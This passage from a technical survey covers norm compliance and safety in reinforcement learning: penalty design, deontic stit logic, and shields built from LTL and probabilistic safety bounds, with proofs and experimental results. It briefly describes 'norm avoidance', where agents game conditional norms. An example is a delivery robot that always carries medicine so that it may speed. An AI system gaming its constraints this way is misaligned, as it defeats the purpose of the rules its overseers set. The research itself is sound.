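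Both problems appear in the game. The only way to the market leads through a dangerous cell, so under full compliance the merchant can never leave its home area. Under weak compliance, the best path goes through that cell and a second one that the merchant could have avoided. An older system runs a theorem prover at each step to filter the merchant's actions. With this system, the merchant negotiates in the first cell and avoids the second, as desired. The test was small, and the game had no randomness. Neufeld and colleagues picked the best compliant paths by hand because the shielding tool they wanted was still under development.

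The 2024 method solves the pacifist case by giving each norm its own formula and penalty. It deducts 5 points for entering a dangerous cell and another 120 for failing to negotiate during an attack. The trained merchant negotiates in the dangerous cell it has to pass through and stays out of the second one.

The formulas describe violations because rewarding compliance can give an agent a reason to dawdle. An agent complies with a conditional norm whenever the condition is false, so it would earn the reward at almost every step. In Neufeld and colleagues' example of a ban on cutting wood, the reward for compliance would have to exceed 103 points to stop the merchant from cutting wood, but stay below 60 to stop it from lingering among the bandits to collect more reward.

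An agent can also get around a conditional constraint by changing whether its condition holds. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses the term "norm avoidance" for agents gaming their norms, much as other agents exploit flaws in a reward. For example, a delivery robot that is allowed to speed only when it carries urgent medicine might learn to carry some at all times.

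Penalties also have to be the right size. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, rank the norms and compute the smallest penalties that make the agent respect the ranking. They prove that an optimal policy then minimises the expected number of violations of the most important norm first, then of the next, and so on. Violations that happen later count for less. Computing the penalties took about two and a half hours for one pair of norms in the merchant game.

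Such a strict ranking works badly when chance is involved. A self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions would stay in the garage, because any trip carries some risk. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) give this example and loosen the ranking so that a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight loss on a major one. They search for suitable penalties by training many agents and scoring their behaviour.

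The test is the game Pac-Man with three norms: eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, do not eat ghosts, and after eating one, perform the action "stop". The first two conflict, so an agent does best by eating exactly one ghost. An agent trained only for points ate 3.6 ghosts per game and failed to stop afterwards 3.4 times. The best agent trained with the norms ate 1.1 ghosts per game and failed to stop in about 3 games out of 1,000. Training with the norms lowered the average score from about 1,500 to 1,030.

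These methods make violations rare, but an owner can't use them to specify how rare. A penalty cannot make tossing a coin the delivery robot's only optimal policy, and ranking "do not crash" strictly above everything else makes the robot always pick "slow". Expressing a norm with a 5% limit needs a logic that contains both obligations and probabilities.

### "Ought to see to it that"

Expected Act Utilitarian logic (EAU) combines the two. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, build its formulas from PCTL formulas Φ by the rule

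A ::= Φ | ¬A | A ∧ A | [α cstit: A] | ⊗[α cstit: A].

The formula [α cstit: A] means that the agent α sees to it that A, and ⊗[α cstit: A] means that α ought to see to it that A. "Stit" is short for "sees to it that", and the c stands for the philosopher Brian Chellas.

The logic unrolls an MDP into a tree. Each visit to a state becomes a moment, and each path through the tree is a history. An action is the set of histories that are still possible once the agent has taken it. On a given history, the agent sees to it that A if A holds on every history its current action leaves possible. Suppose a delivery robot can't crash if it picks "slow" but might if it picks "fast". When it picks "slow", it sees to it that it won't crash. When it picks "fast", it doesn't see to this even if it delivers safely, because its action left a crash possible.

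An agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A. An optimal action K at a moment m is one with the highest expected reward Q(K), where

Q(K) = Σ_{m′} Pr(m′ | m) · max_{K′} Q(K′),

m′ ranges over the moments to which K can lead, and K′ over the actions available there. The equation resembles the one for crash risk, with reward in place of risk and a maximum in place of the minimum.

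EAU can distinguish an action that guarantees safety from one that doesn't, but it still doesn't refer to actions by name. It identifies an action by the histories the action leaves possible, so swapping the names "fast" and "slow" changes nothing. Makarova and Abbas point out that a variant of stit logic gives each action a type, such as "fast", and they consider this variant a better match for MDPs.

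One action often isn't enough to guarantee an outcome. In an example from Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, an agent can take a gamble worth 7.5 on average or move on to a second choice. At the second choice, it can ensure A, which is worth 7, or take another gamble, worth 6.8. The first gamble is the best option, but if ensuring A were worth 10, the agent should move on and then ensure A. Even then, moving on wouldn't guarantee A, because the agent could still choose the second gamble. So the agent has no duty to see to it that A by its current action.

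Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a version for whole policies. The formula [α s-stit: A] is true on a history if some policy that allows that history guarantees A. The formula ⊗[α s-stit: A] is true if every optimal policy guarantees A. This holds in the example with 10 points, so the agent there has a duty to ensure A.

This second definition makes obligations easy to check. The program computes an optimal policy, deletes all transitions the policy doesn't use, and checks the PCTL formula on the Markov chain that remains. The formula gets the fixed-policy reading, so two bounds inside the same "ought" refer to the same policy. However, the definition covers all optimal policies and the program checks only one, so a result of "true" may be wrong when several policies are optimal.

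Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested the program on a model of a cart that balances a pole. The model has 50,000 states and more than 3 million transitions. Checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds in the cases they list. Checking whether any policy could guarantee the same formula took longer, 47 to 63 seconds, because the program had to work with the full MDP instead of a chain with fewer than 200,000 transitions.

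### The windy drone

Their main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital across a small grid. In strong wind, each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. It earns 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so it learns the shortest route, which passes a playground. The designers want it to satisfy

⊗[drone s-stit: P≥0.75(G ¬playground)].

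The policy with the highest reward almost never avoids the playground, so the obligation is false. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas change the policy and keep the reward function fixed. They treat the probability of each action in each state as adjustable and compute how small changes to these probabilities affect the policy's reward and its probability of avoiding the playground.

Following the average of the two directions of improvement raised that probability to almost 1, but the expected reward fell from 142 to just under 110. Another method changes the policy to raise the probability when it is below 0.75, and to raise the reward otherwise. With this method, the probability hovered around 0.75 and the reward reached almost 120.

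EAU can also handle duties that arise from a violation, because it evaluates them in the state after the violation. In a version of the example with a high reward at a checkpoint, the drone's duty is to reach the checkpoint on its next move with probability at least 0.7. If it ends up further north instead, it then has a duty to try to return to the start. The program verified this by forcing the drone north and checking the second duty there. However, a drone that slips north hasn't broken the first duty, since it chose the right action and had bad luck.

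### Is a duty whatever maximises reward?

In EAU, an agent ought to bring about whatever all its optimal policies bring about. For the delivery robot this has an odd result. If it earns 1 point per delivery and nothing otherwise, its only optimal policy is to always pick "fast", so

⊗[robot s-stit: P≥0.1(F crash)]

is true. The robot ought to see to it that it crashes with probability at least 0.1. The windy drone has a similar problem. Its reward gives it no duty to avoid the playground, and changing its policy doesn't create one, because the optimal policy for that reward is still the old one.

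Makarova and Abbas respond by separating the mission from the norm. The given reward describes only the mission, and duties come from a second, implicit reward whose optimal policies are the ones that satisfy the norm. The reward for deliveries therefore no longer creates duties, so the robot's duty to crash disappears.

But nobody writes the second reward down, and it may not exist. Makarova and Abbas mention proofs that rewards for single steps cannot capture some LTL requirements, and they suspect the same is true of PCTL. The designer would then need a rule for assigning a value to each whole history. That rule would itself be a logical description of good behaviour, so the explanation would be circular. They admit this seems to make the second reward unnecessary, although stit logics normally derive obligations from it.

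Assigning values to whole histories may not be enough either. In the delivery robot example, the expected value is linear in x, the probability of picking "fast", just as it is with a crash penalty. The optimal policies are therefore x = 0 alone, x = 1 alone, or all policies, so no choice of values makes exactly the policies within the 5% crash limit optimal. Makarova and Abbas avoid the problem here by allowing only deterministic policies. Of these, only "slow" meets the limit, and any penalty for crashing, with no reward for deliveries, makes it the only optimal policy.

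*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) takes a different approach, in which an agent ought to do what maximises expected "deontic utility" given its beliefs. The paper presents this as a first step towards a logic in which new information can also change an agent's beliefs and duties. Tying duties to beliefs helps in judging a misinformed agent, but the designer still has to supply the utility. Makarova and Abbas also mention a stit logic by van Berkel and Lyon that has obligations but no utilities. For a designer who already knows the norm, it seems simplest to treat the formula as given, as Makarova and Abbas's algorithm does in practice.

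### Improving a policy under a norm

The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest mission reward among those that satisfy a PCTL formula of the form P≥λ(Φ₁ U Φ₂). It starts with a policy that satisfies the formula and then goes through the states one by one. For each action a in a state s it computes

Y(s, a) = Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′),

where x(s′) is the probability of satisfying the "until" from s′ under the current policy. Unlike Q(s, a), which assumes the safest possible future, Y(s, a) assumes that the agent continues as it does now. The algorithm discards actions with Y(s, a) below λ and switches to the remaining action with the highest expected reward if this is an improvement. It stops when no state changes any more.

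Makarova and Abbas prove that the algorithm's result is a local optimum, meaning that no change of action in a single state would raise the reward without breaking the constraint. A policy that differs in several states may still be better. In a model with six states, the algorithm stopped at a policy worth 26 points, while the best one was worth 79. Occasionally changing actions at random helps the algorithm escape such policies. With a second formula on the same model, the best setting found the global optimum in 42 of 100 runs.

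The proof also assumes that the test with λ in each state keeps the whole policy within the constraint, which is not always true. Suppose a robot must reach its goal with probability at least λ = 0.5. Its only available first move leads to a corridor with probability 0.5 and to failure otherwise. In the corridor, a careful action always reaches the goal, so the robot succeeds with probability 0.5. Another action earns a higher reward but reaches the goal only half the time. It passes the test in the corridor, because 0.5 is not below λ, but it lowers the overall probability of success to 0.25. Recomputing the probability at the start state before accepting each change to the policy would prevent this.

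Both this repair and the original algorithm consider only deterministic policies, so they would miss the coin-toss policy under the 5% crash limit. The linear program from multi-objective model checking finds it if set to maximise the delivery probability.

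## Why are most shields built from LTL safety formulas?

The linear program for multi-objective queries and the algorithm by Makarova and Abbas both fix a whole policy before the agent acts. A shield instead leaves the policy to the agent and checks its actions one at a time. Most shields enforce LTL safety formulas because such a formula is true or false of each run by itself, so a shield can enforce it on the current run without information about what the agent would do on any other.

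*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents the construction that later papers treat as the classical one. The construction takes a safety formula and a rough model of the environment, and computes the safe actions for every situation before the agent begins to learn.

### From the formula to an automaton

Every path that violates a safety formula has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, after which no continuation can satisfy the formula. G ¬crash is a safety formula, and its bad prefixes are the ones that contain a crash. F delivered is not a safety formula, because a robot that hasn't delivered yet might still do so. In their lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan give a simple grammar for safety formulas, in which "not" may stand only in front of labels and the other operators are "and", "or", X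 and G.

One can add the weak until, a W b, which is true if a holds until b does, or if a holds forever. Suppose a hospital robot has to obey the rule "after a fault, never act fast until reset". The formula is

G (fault → (¬fast W reset)).

With U in place of W, the formula would also require a reset to happen eventually, so it would no longer be a safety formula.

The next step turns the formula into an automaton that detects bad prefixes. Alshiekh and colleagues let the automaton read the agent's action along with the labels, so a rule can mention "fast" directly. The rule about faults needs three memory states, "clear", "faulty" and "error". A fault moves the automaton from "clear" to "faulty", and a reset moves it back. If the robot acts fast while the automaton is in "faulty", the automaton enters "error" and stays there. For long formulas, building the automaton can take as much computation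 as it does for LTL in general.

### A game against chance

The model of the environment lists the labels that can follow each action, without their probabilities. It can leave out everything that doesn't matter for safety, but it must include every outcome that can happen.

The construction combines the model and the automaton into a product, as when calculating LTL probabilities. It then treats the product as a game of the kind Chatterjee and colleagues describe, in which an opponent can pick any outcome the model permits, however improbable. The agent wins if the run never reaches an error.

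To find the states from which the agent can win, one needs the controllable predecessor of a set Z. This is the set of states in which the agent has an action whose outcomes all lie in Z:

CPre(Z) = {s : there is an action a such that every s′ in Post(s, a) is in Z},

where Post(s, a) contains the states to which a can lead from s. This is the combination of "some action" and "all outcomes" for which CTL has no operator. The algorithm starts with W₀, the set of all states without an error, and computes

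Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∩ CPre(Wᵢ)

until the set stops shrinking. The result, W, is the winning region.

W is the largest set of error-free states in which every state has an action that keeps all outcomes inside the set. To see why, let Z be any set with this property. Z lies in W₀. If Z lies in Wᵢ, then each state in Z has an action that stays in Z and therefore in Wᵢ, so Z also lies in Wᵢ₊₁. The algorithm therefore never removes any part of Z.

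Suppose the hospital robot makes rounds from its dock through a hall, a one-way lane and a crossing, then back to the dock. At the dock it can reset itself or drive slowly to the hall. In the hall it can drive slowly into the lane or back to the dock. From the lane it can only drive slowly to the crossing, where traffic forces it to choose "fast". Faults can occur only between the dock and the hall. Four places and two memory states give eight states without an error.

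| Round | Removed from the set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | crossing, faulty | the only action is "fast", which breaks the rule |
| 2 | lane, faulty | the only action leads to the crossing, still faulty |
| 3 | nothing | a faulty robot in the hall can turn back |

The shield allows an action if all its outcomes lie in W. In the hall, it allows both actions when the memory is "clear", but only turning back when the memory is "faulty". The blocked move is slow and looks harmless, but it would force the robot to break the rule two moves later.

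Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the same kind of planning ahead with a 100-litre water tank. An open valve adds up to 2 litres per second, the outflow may be zero, and the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. If the valve opened at 94 litres, the tank could reach 100 and overflow, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres.

### Filtering and correcting

A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

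A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and Könighofer and colleagues note that several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield works with any agent, including a trained agent with no information about the shield. During training, the designer has to decide how to score an action that the shield replaces. If the agent receives the reward for the replacement action, it has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe one. If it receives a penalty instead, it learns that the unsafe action is bad without carrying it out. With either method, the trained agent may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on.

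Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank actions, and the post-shield picks the highest-ranked safe one. In one of their grid worlds, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the optimal path.

An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with a shield, as long as the shield's rules stay fixed and the agent can observe the shield's memory, because the shield and environment then form another MDP. If the hospital robot couldn't observe that memory, the same choice in the hall would sometimes take it into the lane and sometimes back to the dock, with nothing in its observations to explain the difference.

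### Why both guarantees hold

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible.

A shield is correct if no run of the shielded agent violates the formula. If the agent starts in W, it always has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to a state in W. The run therefore never leaves W and never reaches an error. Since every violation of a safety formula produces an error after finitely many steps, the infinite run satisfies the formula.

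Minimum interference means that the shield blocks an action only if it could not otherwise guarantee safety. A blocked action can lead to a state outside W, one that the algorithm removed in some round i because every action available there could lead to an error or to a state removed earlier. The opponent can therefore force an error within i steps, whatever the agent does. If every outcome in the model has a positive probability, so does this sequence of outcomes, and no later policy can reduce the risk to zero.

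However, the model may include outcomes that never happen in reality, so the shield may block a safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore state the guarantee relative to the model. For every blocked action, they construct an MDP that fits the model and in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does later.

Heck and colleagues express a shield's two guarantees in terms of policies. If the acceptable probability of a violation is 0, the classical shield makes every policy safe and leaves policies that are already safe unchanged.

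### One run at a time

Neither proof refers to the agent's policy. Each run must satisfy the formula on its own, and the shield can enforce this on the current run using only the history so far, regardless of what the agent would have done after a different outcome. Every run the shield allows satisfies the formula, so every shielded policy satisfies it with probability 1. The universal and fixed-policy readings therefore give the same answer.

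A probability bound doesn't split up in this way. Suppose the delivery robot picks "fast" and delivers its parcel. It could have tossed a coin to choose, which meets the 5% crash limit, or it could be following a policy of always picking "fast", which doesn't. A shield that receives only the run cannot tell whether it should have stepped in. Heck and colleagues explain that a probability bound applies to the whole tree of possible runs, while a shield observes a single path through it. They prove that, for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs on which no shield can offer both guarantees.

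CTL formulas such as AG EF base raise a similar difficulty, since no single run shows whether a way back to base existed at every point. LTL formulas other than safety formulas can be evaluated on single runs, but they give a shield no clear moment to act. If a drone must eventually reach its destination, any intervention might be premature, because the drone might have gone there by itself a little later.

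### From grid worlds to billions of states

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. Where they report computation times, each shield took at most about two seconds to compute. The shielded agents broke none of the safety rules and usually learned faster than unshielded ones, though in Seaquest the score stayed about the same.

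The 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues reports that current methods can handle environments with billions of states. Designers keep models small by dropping features that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. In one demonstration, a drone delivers packages while a second drone flies in the same area. The shield treats the second drone as an opponent that is trying to collide, so the safety guarantee holds however that drone behaves. The shielded agent never violated the safety rule and needed a fraction of the unshielded agent's training time. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but violated the rule many times first.

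Some safety rules require a shield to remember recent positions. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) build shields that limit a vehicle's speed, its acceleration and the rate at which the acceleration changes. If s_t is the position at step t, and each step lasts one unit of time, the acceleration is s_t − 2s_{t−1} + s_{t−2}. A limit on acceleration therefore involves three consecutive positions, but the shield has to store only two, because the third is the next position, which it is about to check. In general, a rule about k + 1 consecutive positions requires the shield to store at most k of them, and Cano and colleagues prove that some rules require all k.

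The number of possible histories grows quickly with k. Cano and colleagues therefore solve the game for position first, then add the limits on speed and acceleration one at a time, discarding losing histories at each stage. On a large grid where this ruled out about 90% of the candidates, it cut the computing time from 48.1 to 19.1 seconds. On another instance it ruled out nothing and took slightly longer than solving everything at once.

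### Making something good happen

Könighofer and colleagues suggest a partial solution for goals that the agent must eventually reach. The shield can keep the agent out of states from which the goal is unreachable. For example, it can stop a drone from draining its battery on the way. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this idea to GR(1) formulas, a class of LTL formulas that can require an agent to reach several goals again and again. Its shield blocks actions that could force the agent into an endless loop in which it never visits one of its goals.

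An agent can obey a shield built from a safety formula and still never reach a goal. If it keeps trying random actions, it will reach the goal eventually, but a trained agent may have stopped exploring.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that enforce the goals themselves. These shields cover all ω-regular properties, which are the properties of infinite runs that finite automata can recognise. Everything LTL can express is ω-regular. The shield sorts some of the agent's actions into three kinds. It never allows unsafe actions, and it makes the agent eventually stop taking "co-live" actions. "Live" actions come in groups, and an agent that keeps returning to the states where a group is available must keep taking actions from that group.

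To enforce this, the shield changes the agent's action probabilities. It counts how often the agent has visited a live group's states since it last used the group. If this number is n and the agent picks a live action with probability μ, the shield replaces μ with μ + γn and rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The enforcement parameter γ determines how fast the added term grows with n. For co-live actions, the shield subtracts γ times the number of past uses. It also drops any action whose probability falls to a threshold θ or below.

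Suppose a robot at a junction keeps working with probability 0.9 and drives home with probability 0.1. Driving home is live, γ is 0.5 and θ is 0.05. After two visits without driving home, the robot drives home on the next visit with probability (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55. After 34 such visits, the probability of working has fallen to 0.9/18 = 0.05, so the shield removes working as an option and the robot drives home for certain.

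Minimum interference is harder to define here because no finite run violates a goal that the agent only has to reach eventually. Anand and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. For runs of any given length, one can choose γ and θ small enough that every run that could still satisfy the property remains almost as probable as before.

They tested the method on 383 random grids. Each robot was trained to maximise its average reward and had to keep visiting a particular region. For comparison, they added random noise to the trained policies, which makes the robots wander into the region by chance. Robots with the shield visited the region much more often than those with noisy policies, for a similar reward. A higher γ led to more visits and less reward, especially when the region was far from where the robot earned its reward.

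### Recovery policies

All these shields require advance information about which outcomes each action can have. *RECREG*, a method by Goodall and Belardinelli, also works without it. The method handles regular safety properties, whose bad prefixes can be recognised by a finite automaton. These include all LTL safety formulas. *RECREG* still uses the product with the automaton but allows some risk.

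The method trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid errors. When the task policy proposes an action at step t, the shield estimates the probability of ever reaching an error if the agent takes this action and follows the backup policy afterwards. If the estimate is below a limit ε_t, the agent takes the action; otherwise, the backup policy picks the action. The limits for all steps add up to at most ε, the total risk that the designer accepts. For example, the limits ε_t = 6ε/(π²(t + 1)²) add up to exactly ε over an unlimited run.

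If the backup policy starts with no risk, each accepted action adds less than ε_t to the total risk, which therefore stays within ε. The paper's theorem also allows the backup policy to start with a risk just below ε, without deducting it from the limits. This seems too permissive, because if the first step carries an unavoidable risk of 0.9ε, the task policy could still use up the limits for all later steps, and the total could come close to 2ε.

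If the model is known, a program can compute the error probabilities exactly. Otherwise, the agent estimates the model from its experience or learns the error probabilities directly, and the guarantees apply only once it has enough data. In experiments, the exact version of *RECREG* earned more reward on all four tasks than ProbShield, a method that divides the permitted risk among the possible next states. On a grid world with bombs and a safety requirement of 0.99, it earned 26.3 against ProbShield's 19.0. In Seaquest, where the submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, *RECREG* used a learned neural model of the game. It scored higher than the methods it was compared with, and violations were rare.

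### The price of zero risk

Classical shields treat an outcome with a probability of one in a billion like any other. If a fault could also occur while the hospital robot drives through the lane, the robot might arrive at the crossing with a fault even if it entered the lane without one. The algorithm would then remove both lane states in the second round, and the shield would confine the robot to the dock and the hall.

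In another test by Könighofer and colleagues, wind had a 5% chance of pushing a drone off course. A shield that accepted no risk over the next 20 steps made the drone take the longest route, around a building. The drone learned more slowly and earned less reward in the end than with shields that accepted a small risk.

If every action carries some risk, there may be no shield. The one-button robot can only press "go", which might cause a crash, so the first round removes its initial state from the winning region. Its owner can only relax the requirement.

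The delivery robot does have a safe action. The shield blocks "fast" because it can end in a crash, leaving only "slow", so the probability of delivery falls to 0.6. The coin toss would deliver more often and stay within the owner's 5% limit, but half the time it would result in "fast", which the shield forbids.

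## Can a shield enforce a bound on probability?

The delivery robot's owner accepts a 5% crash probability. To use that allowance, a shield would have to permit some risky actions and intervene before their combined risk exceeds 5%, but the first widely used design evaluates each action separately.

### Comparing risks one action at a time

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2020, proposed the δ-shield. It compares the action value Q(s, a), the risk of taking action a in state s and then acting as safely as possible, with m(s), the value of the safest action there. The δ-shield allows a if

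δ · Q(s, a) ≤ m(s),

where the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain. The rule compares actions with each other because a fixed limit might rule out every action in a dangerous state, whereas the safest action always passes this test.

Jansen and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating these values on a model that contains only what matters for safety. In their experiments, this model was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full one. They tested the shield on Pac-Man and service robots in a warehouse. Shielded agents violated the safety rules less often than unshielded ones, performed better, and needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes.

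However, the rule doesn't limit the total risk. In a version of an example from Heck and colleagues, a robot crosses three courtyards. In each of the first two, it can take a shortcut, where it crashes with probability 0.1, or a detour with no risk. The third has only one path, where the robot crashes with probability 0.1. Suppose its owner accepts a total crash probability of 0.2.

At the start, the detour has a value of 0.1, because the third courtyard is still ahead. The shortcut has a value of 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows the shortcut, since 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.095 is below 0.1. The numbers are the same in the second courtyard, so the shield allows that shortcut too. A robot that takes both crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If there were ten optional shortcuts instead of two and the robot took them all, the probability would be about 0.69.

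The rule fails because it measures risk from the current state onwards. A robot that has survived the first shortcut is in the same state as one that took the detour, and the shield keeps no record of which route the robot took.

A larger δ would block these shortcuts, but no single value works for every MDP. Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ and every bound strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which the δ-shield allows a first action that breaks the bound. For example, with δ = 0.5 and a bound of 0.2, the shield allows an action with a risk of 0.3 when the safest action has a risk of 0.2.

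The rule can also be too strict. The delivery robot's "slow" action has a risk of 0, so the shield blocks "fast" for every δ above 0, even if the owner raises the limit to 10%, which no policy of this robot exceeds. An additive version of the rule, which uses the difference between two risks instead of their ratio, avoids this problem but doesn't keep a record of past risks either.

### Two guarantees

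To find out what a better shield could achieve, Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes a history h and a proposed choice d and returns the choice the agent carries out. A choice is a probability distribution over actions. The history contains the past states and actions, and the distribution from which the agent drew each action. The shield can therefore distinguish a robot that tossed a coin and got "fast" from one that was certain to pick "fast", but it has no access to the rest of the policy.

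They call the classical shield's two guarantees strong safety and strong permissiveness. Strong safety means that every policy keeps its crash probability within the bound ν when it runs behind the shield. Strong permissiveness means that the shield leaves every policy that is already safe unchanged.

For the delivery robot, one shield has both properties. If the robot proposes to pick "fast" with probability x, the shield allows the proposal when 0.1x ≤ 0.05 and otherwise makes the robot pick "slow". This works because the robot makes only one choice, so its first proposal specifies its whole policy.

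If ν = 1, every policy is safe, so a shield that never intervenes has both guarantees on every MDP. For bounds strictly between 0 and 1, however, a five-state MDP is enough to rule out a shield with both guarantees.

### The proof

In this example, ν = 0.5, and chance sends a robot to an east or a west room, each with probability 0.5. In either room it can "stop", which is safe, or "drive on", which always ends in a crash. The five states are the start, the two rooms, the crash and a safe end.

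| East room | West room | Crash probability | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | 0 | yes |
| drive on | stop | 0.5 | yes |
| stop | drive on | 0.5 | yes |
| drive on | drive on | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield has both guarantees, and the robot's policy is to drive on in both rooms. This policy is unsafe, so the shield must change the robot's choice in at least one room.

Suppose the shield changes the choice in the east room. Another robot, which drives on in the east room but would stop in the west room, has a safe policy. When this robot is in the east room, the shield receives the same history and the same proposal as before, so it changes this robot's choice too, which contradicts strong permissiveness. If the shield changes the choice in the west room instead, the same argument applies to a robot that drives on only there. Therefore, no shield has both guarantees.

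The same example works for other bounds if the probabilities are changed. For the 5% limit, the robot enters each room with probability 0.05 and otherwise finishes safely. The crash probability is then 0.05 if it drives on in one room and 0.1 if it drives on in both. For bounds above 0.5, one can add some chance of crashing at the start.

Whether the robot may drive on in the east room depends on what it would have done in the west room. A run through the east room doesn't contain that information, so a larger memory wouldn't help.

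### Assuming the best or the worst

A shield can still rely on an assumption about what the agent would do on the branches that didn't occur. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent would act as safely as possible on all of them, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes it would act as dangerously as possible.

The optimistic shield keeps a running total of the risk that the agent has added along the current path. Let s_k be the state at step k, d_k the agent's choice there, and h_k the history up to that point. Let Q(s, d) be the average of the action values Q(s, a), weighted by the probabilities in d. The incurred risk at step t is

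risk(h_t, d_t) = Σ_{k=0}^{t} Pr(h_k) · (Q(s_k, d_k) − m(s_k)).

Each term is the extra risk of a choice compared with the safest one, multiplied by the probability Pr(h_k) of reaching that choice along this path. The shield allows a choice as long as the incurred risk stays within ν − m(s₀), the part of the bound left after unavoidable risk. Once that part is used up, the shield allows only the safest actions.

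In the courtyard example, the bound is 0.2 and the unavoidable risk is 0.1, which leaves a budget of 0.1. If the robot tosses a coin to choose between the shortcut and the detour in the first courtyard, the average action value is 0.5 · 0.19 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045, which is within the budget, so the shield allows the toss.

Suppose the robot then always takes the second shortcut. If the coin flip led to the first shortcut, the robot reaches the second courtyard along this path with probability 0.45. The second shortcut adds 0.45 · 0.09 = 0.0405, for a total of 0.0855. If the coin flip led to the detour, the second shortcut adds 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.045, for a total of 0.09. Both totals are within the budget, so the shield never intervenes. But under this policy the robot crashes with probability 0.2305, which is above the bound, because each total leaves out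 the risk that the second shortcut adds on the other branch.

The optimistic shield is therefore strongly permissive but safe only in the weak sense that, at every point, some safe policy would have made the same choices along this path. Heck and colleagues compare it to treating the policy as innocent until proven guilty.

The pessimistic shield instead adds up how much safer the agent's choices have been than the most dangerous ones, and allows risky actions only once this total is large enough. In the courtyards, the worst policy crashes with probability 0.271, so the total must first reach 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. The coin toss would add only 0.0405, so the shield replaces it with the detour, which adds 0.081. After that, the shield allows any action, because even the worst continuation gives a crash probability of 0.19.

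This shield has strong safety, but it may block safe policies. In the two rooms, it always makes the robot stop, so the crash probability is 0 even though the owner accepts 0.5. The optimistic shield lets the robot drive on in both rooms, and the crash probability can reach 1.

### Saturated shields

Saturated shields lie between these extremes. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if no other safe shield allows all the same policies and at least one more.

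The two-room example has infinitely many saturated shields. For any number p from 0 to 1, a shield can allow the robot to drive on with probability up to p in the east room and up to 1 − p in the west room. The crash probability is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. With p = 1, the robot may always drive on in the east room but must stop in the west room, and with p = 0 the reverse is true. Neither of these shields is more permissive than the other, so the designer has to decide which safe policies to give up.

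Heck and colleagues prove that every MDP has a saturated shield for every bound that some policy can meet. Their general proof relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't provide a way to compute the shield. If no path can return to an earlier state, a linear program can compute a saturated shield.

For other MDPs, the construction approaches a saturated shield step by step. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a list of choices an agent has proposed, for example in a log file. For each choice, a program computes the crash probability of the most dangerous policy that the shield would allow if it also allowed this choice. If the result is within the bound, the shield keeps the choice. The shield is therefore safe at every stage, and further data can only make it more permissive. The order matters, because adding an unimportant choice early can raise the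 crash probability enough that a more useful choice is rejected later.

### Why the shield must not change in mid-run

The same construction works without a log if the shield learns from the agent's own proposals. Heck and colleagues update the shield only between episodes. If the agent proposes a new risky choice, the shield blocks it the first time and may allow it from the next episode on.

Running the check immediately and letting the choice through if it passes can allow unsafe policies, even though every version of the shield is safe by itself. Suppose the robot in the two rooms starts with a shield that always makes it stop. It enters the east room and proposes to drive on. A shield that allows this only in the east room has a worst-case crash probability of 0.5, so the update passes the check. But if chance had sent the robot to the west room, the update there would have passed for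 the same reason. The robot can therefore drive on in whichever room it enters, and it crashes with probability 1.

In effect, the procedure sets p after the room is determined at random, with p = 1 in the east room and p = 0 in the west room. An update between episodes fixes p before the robot enters either room, so the two permissions can't both apply in the same episode.

### Results on four models

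Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a small corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks, and a power-management system that has to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The largest model, one of the drone tasks, has about 87,000 states. On each model they ran a "greedy" agent that ignores safety, a "timid" one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acts at random.

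The table gives the greedy agent's probability of reaching a bad state in the power-management model. The percentages show what share of the agent's actions each shield allowed.

| Shield | Bound 0.01 | Bound 0.05 | Bound 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.479 (about 100%) | 0.479 (about 100%) |
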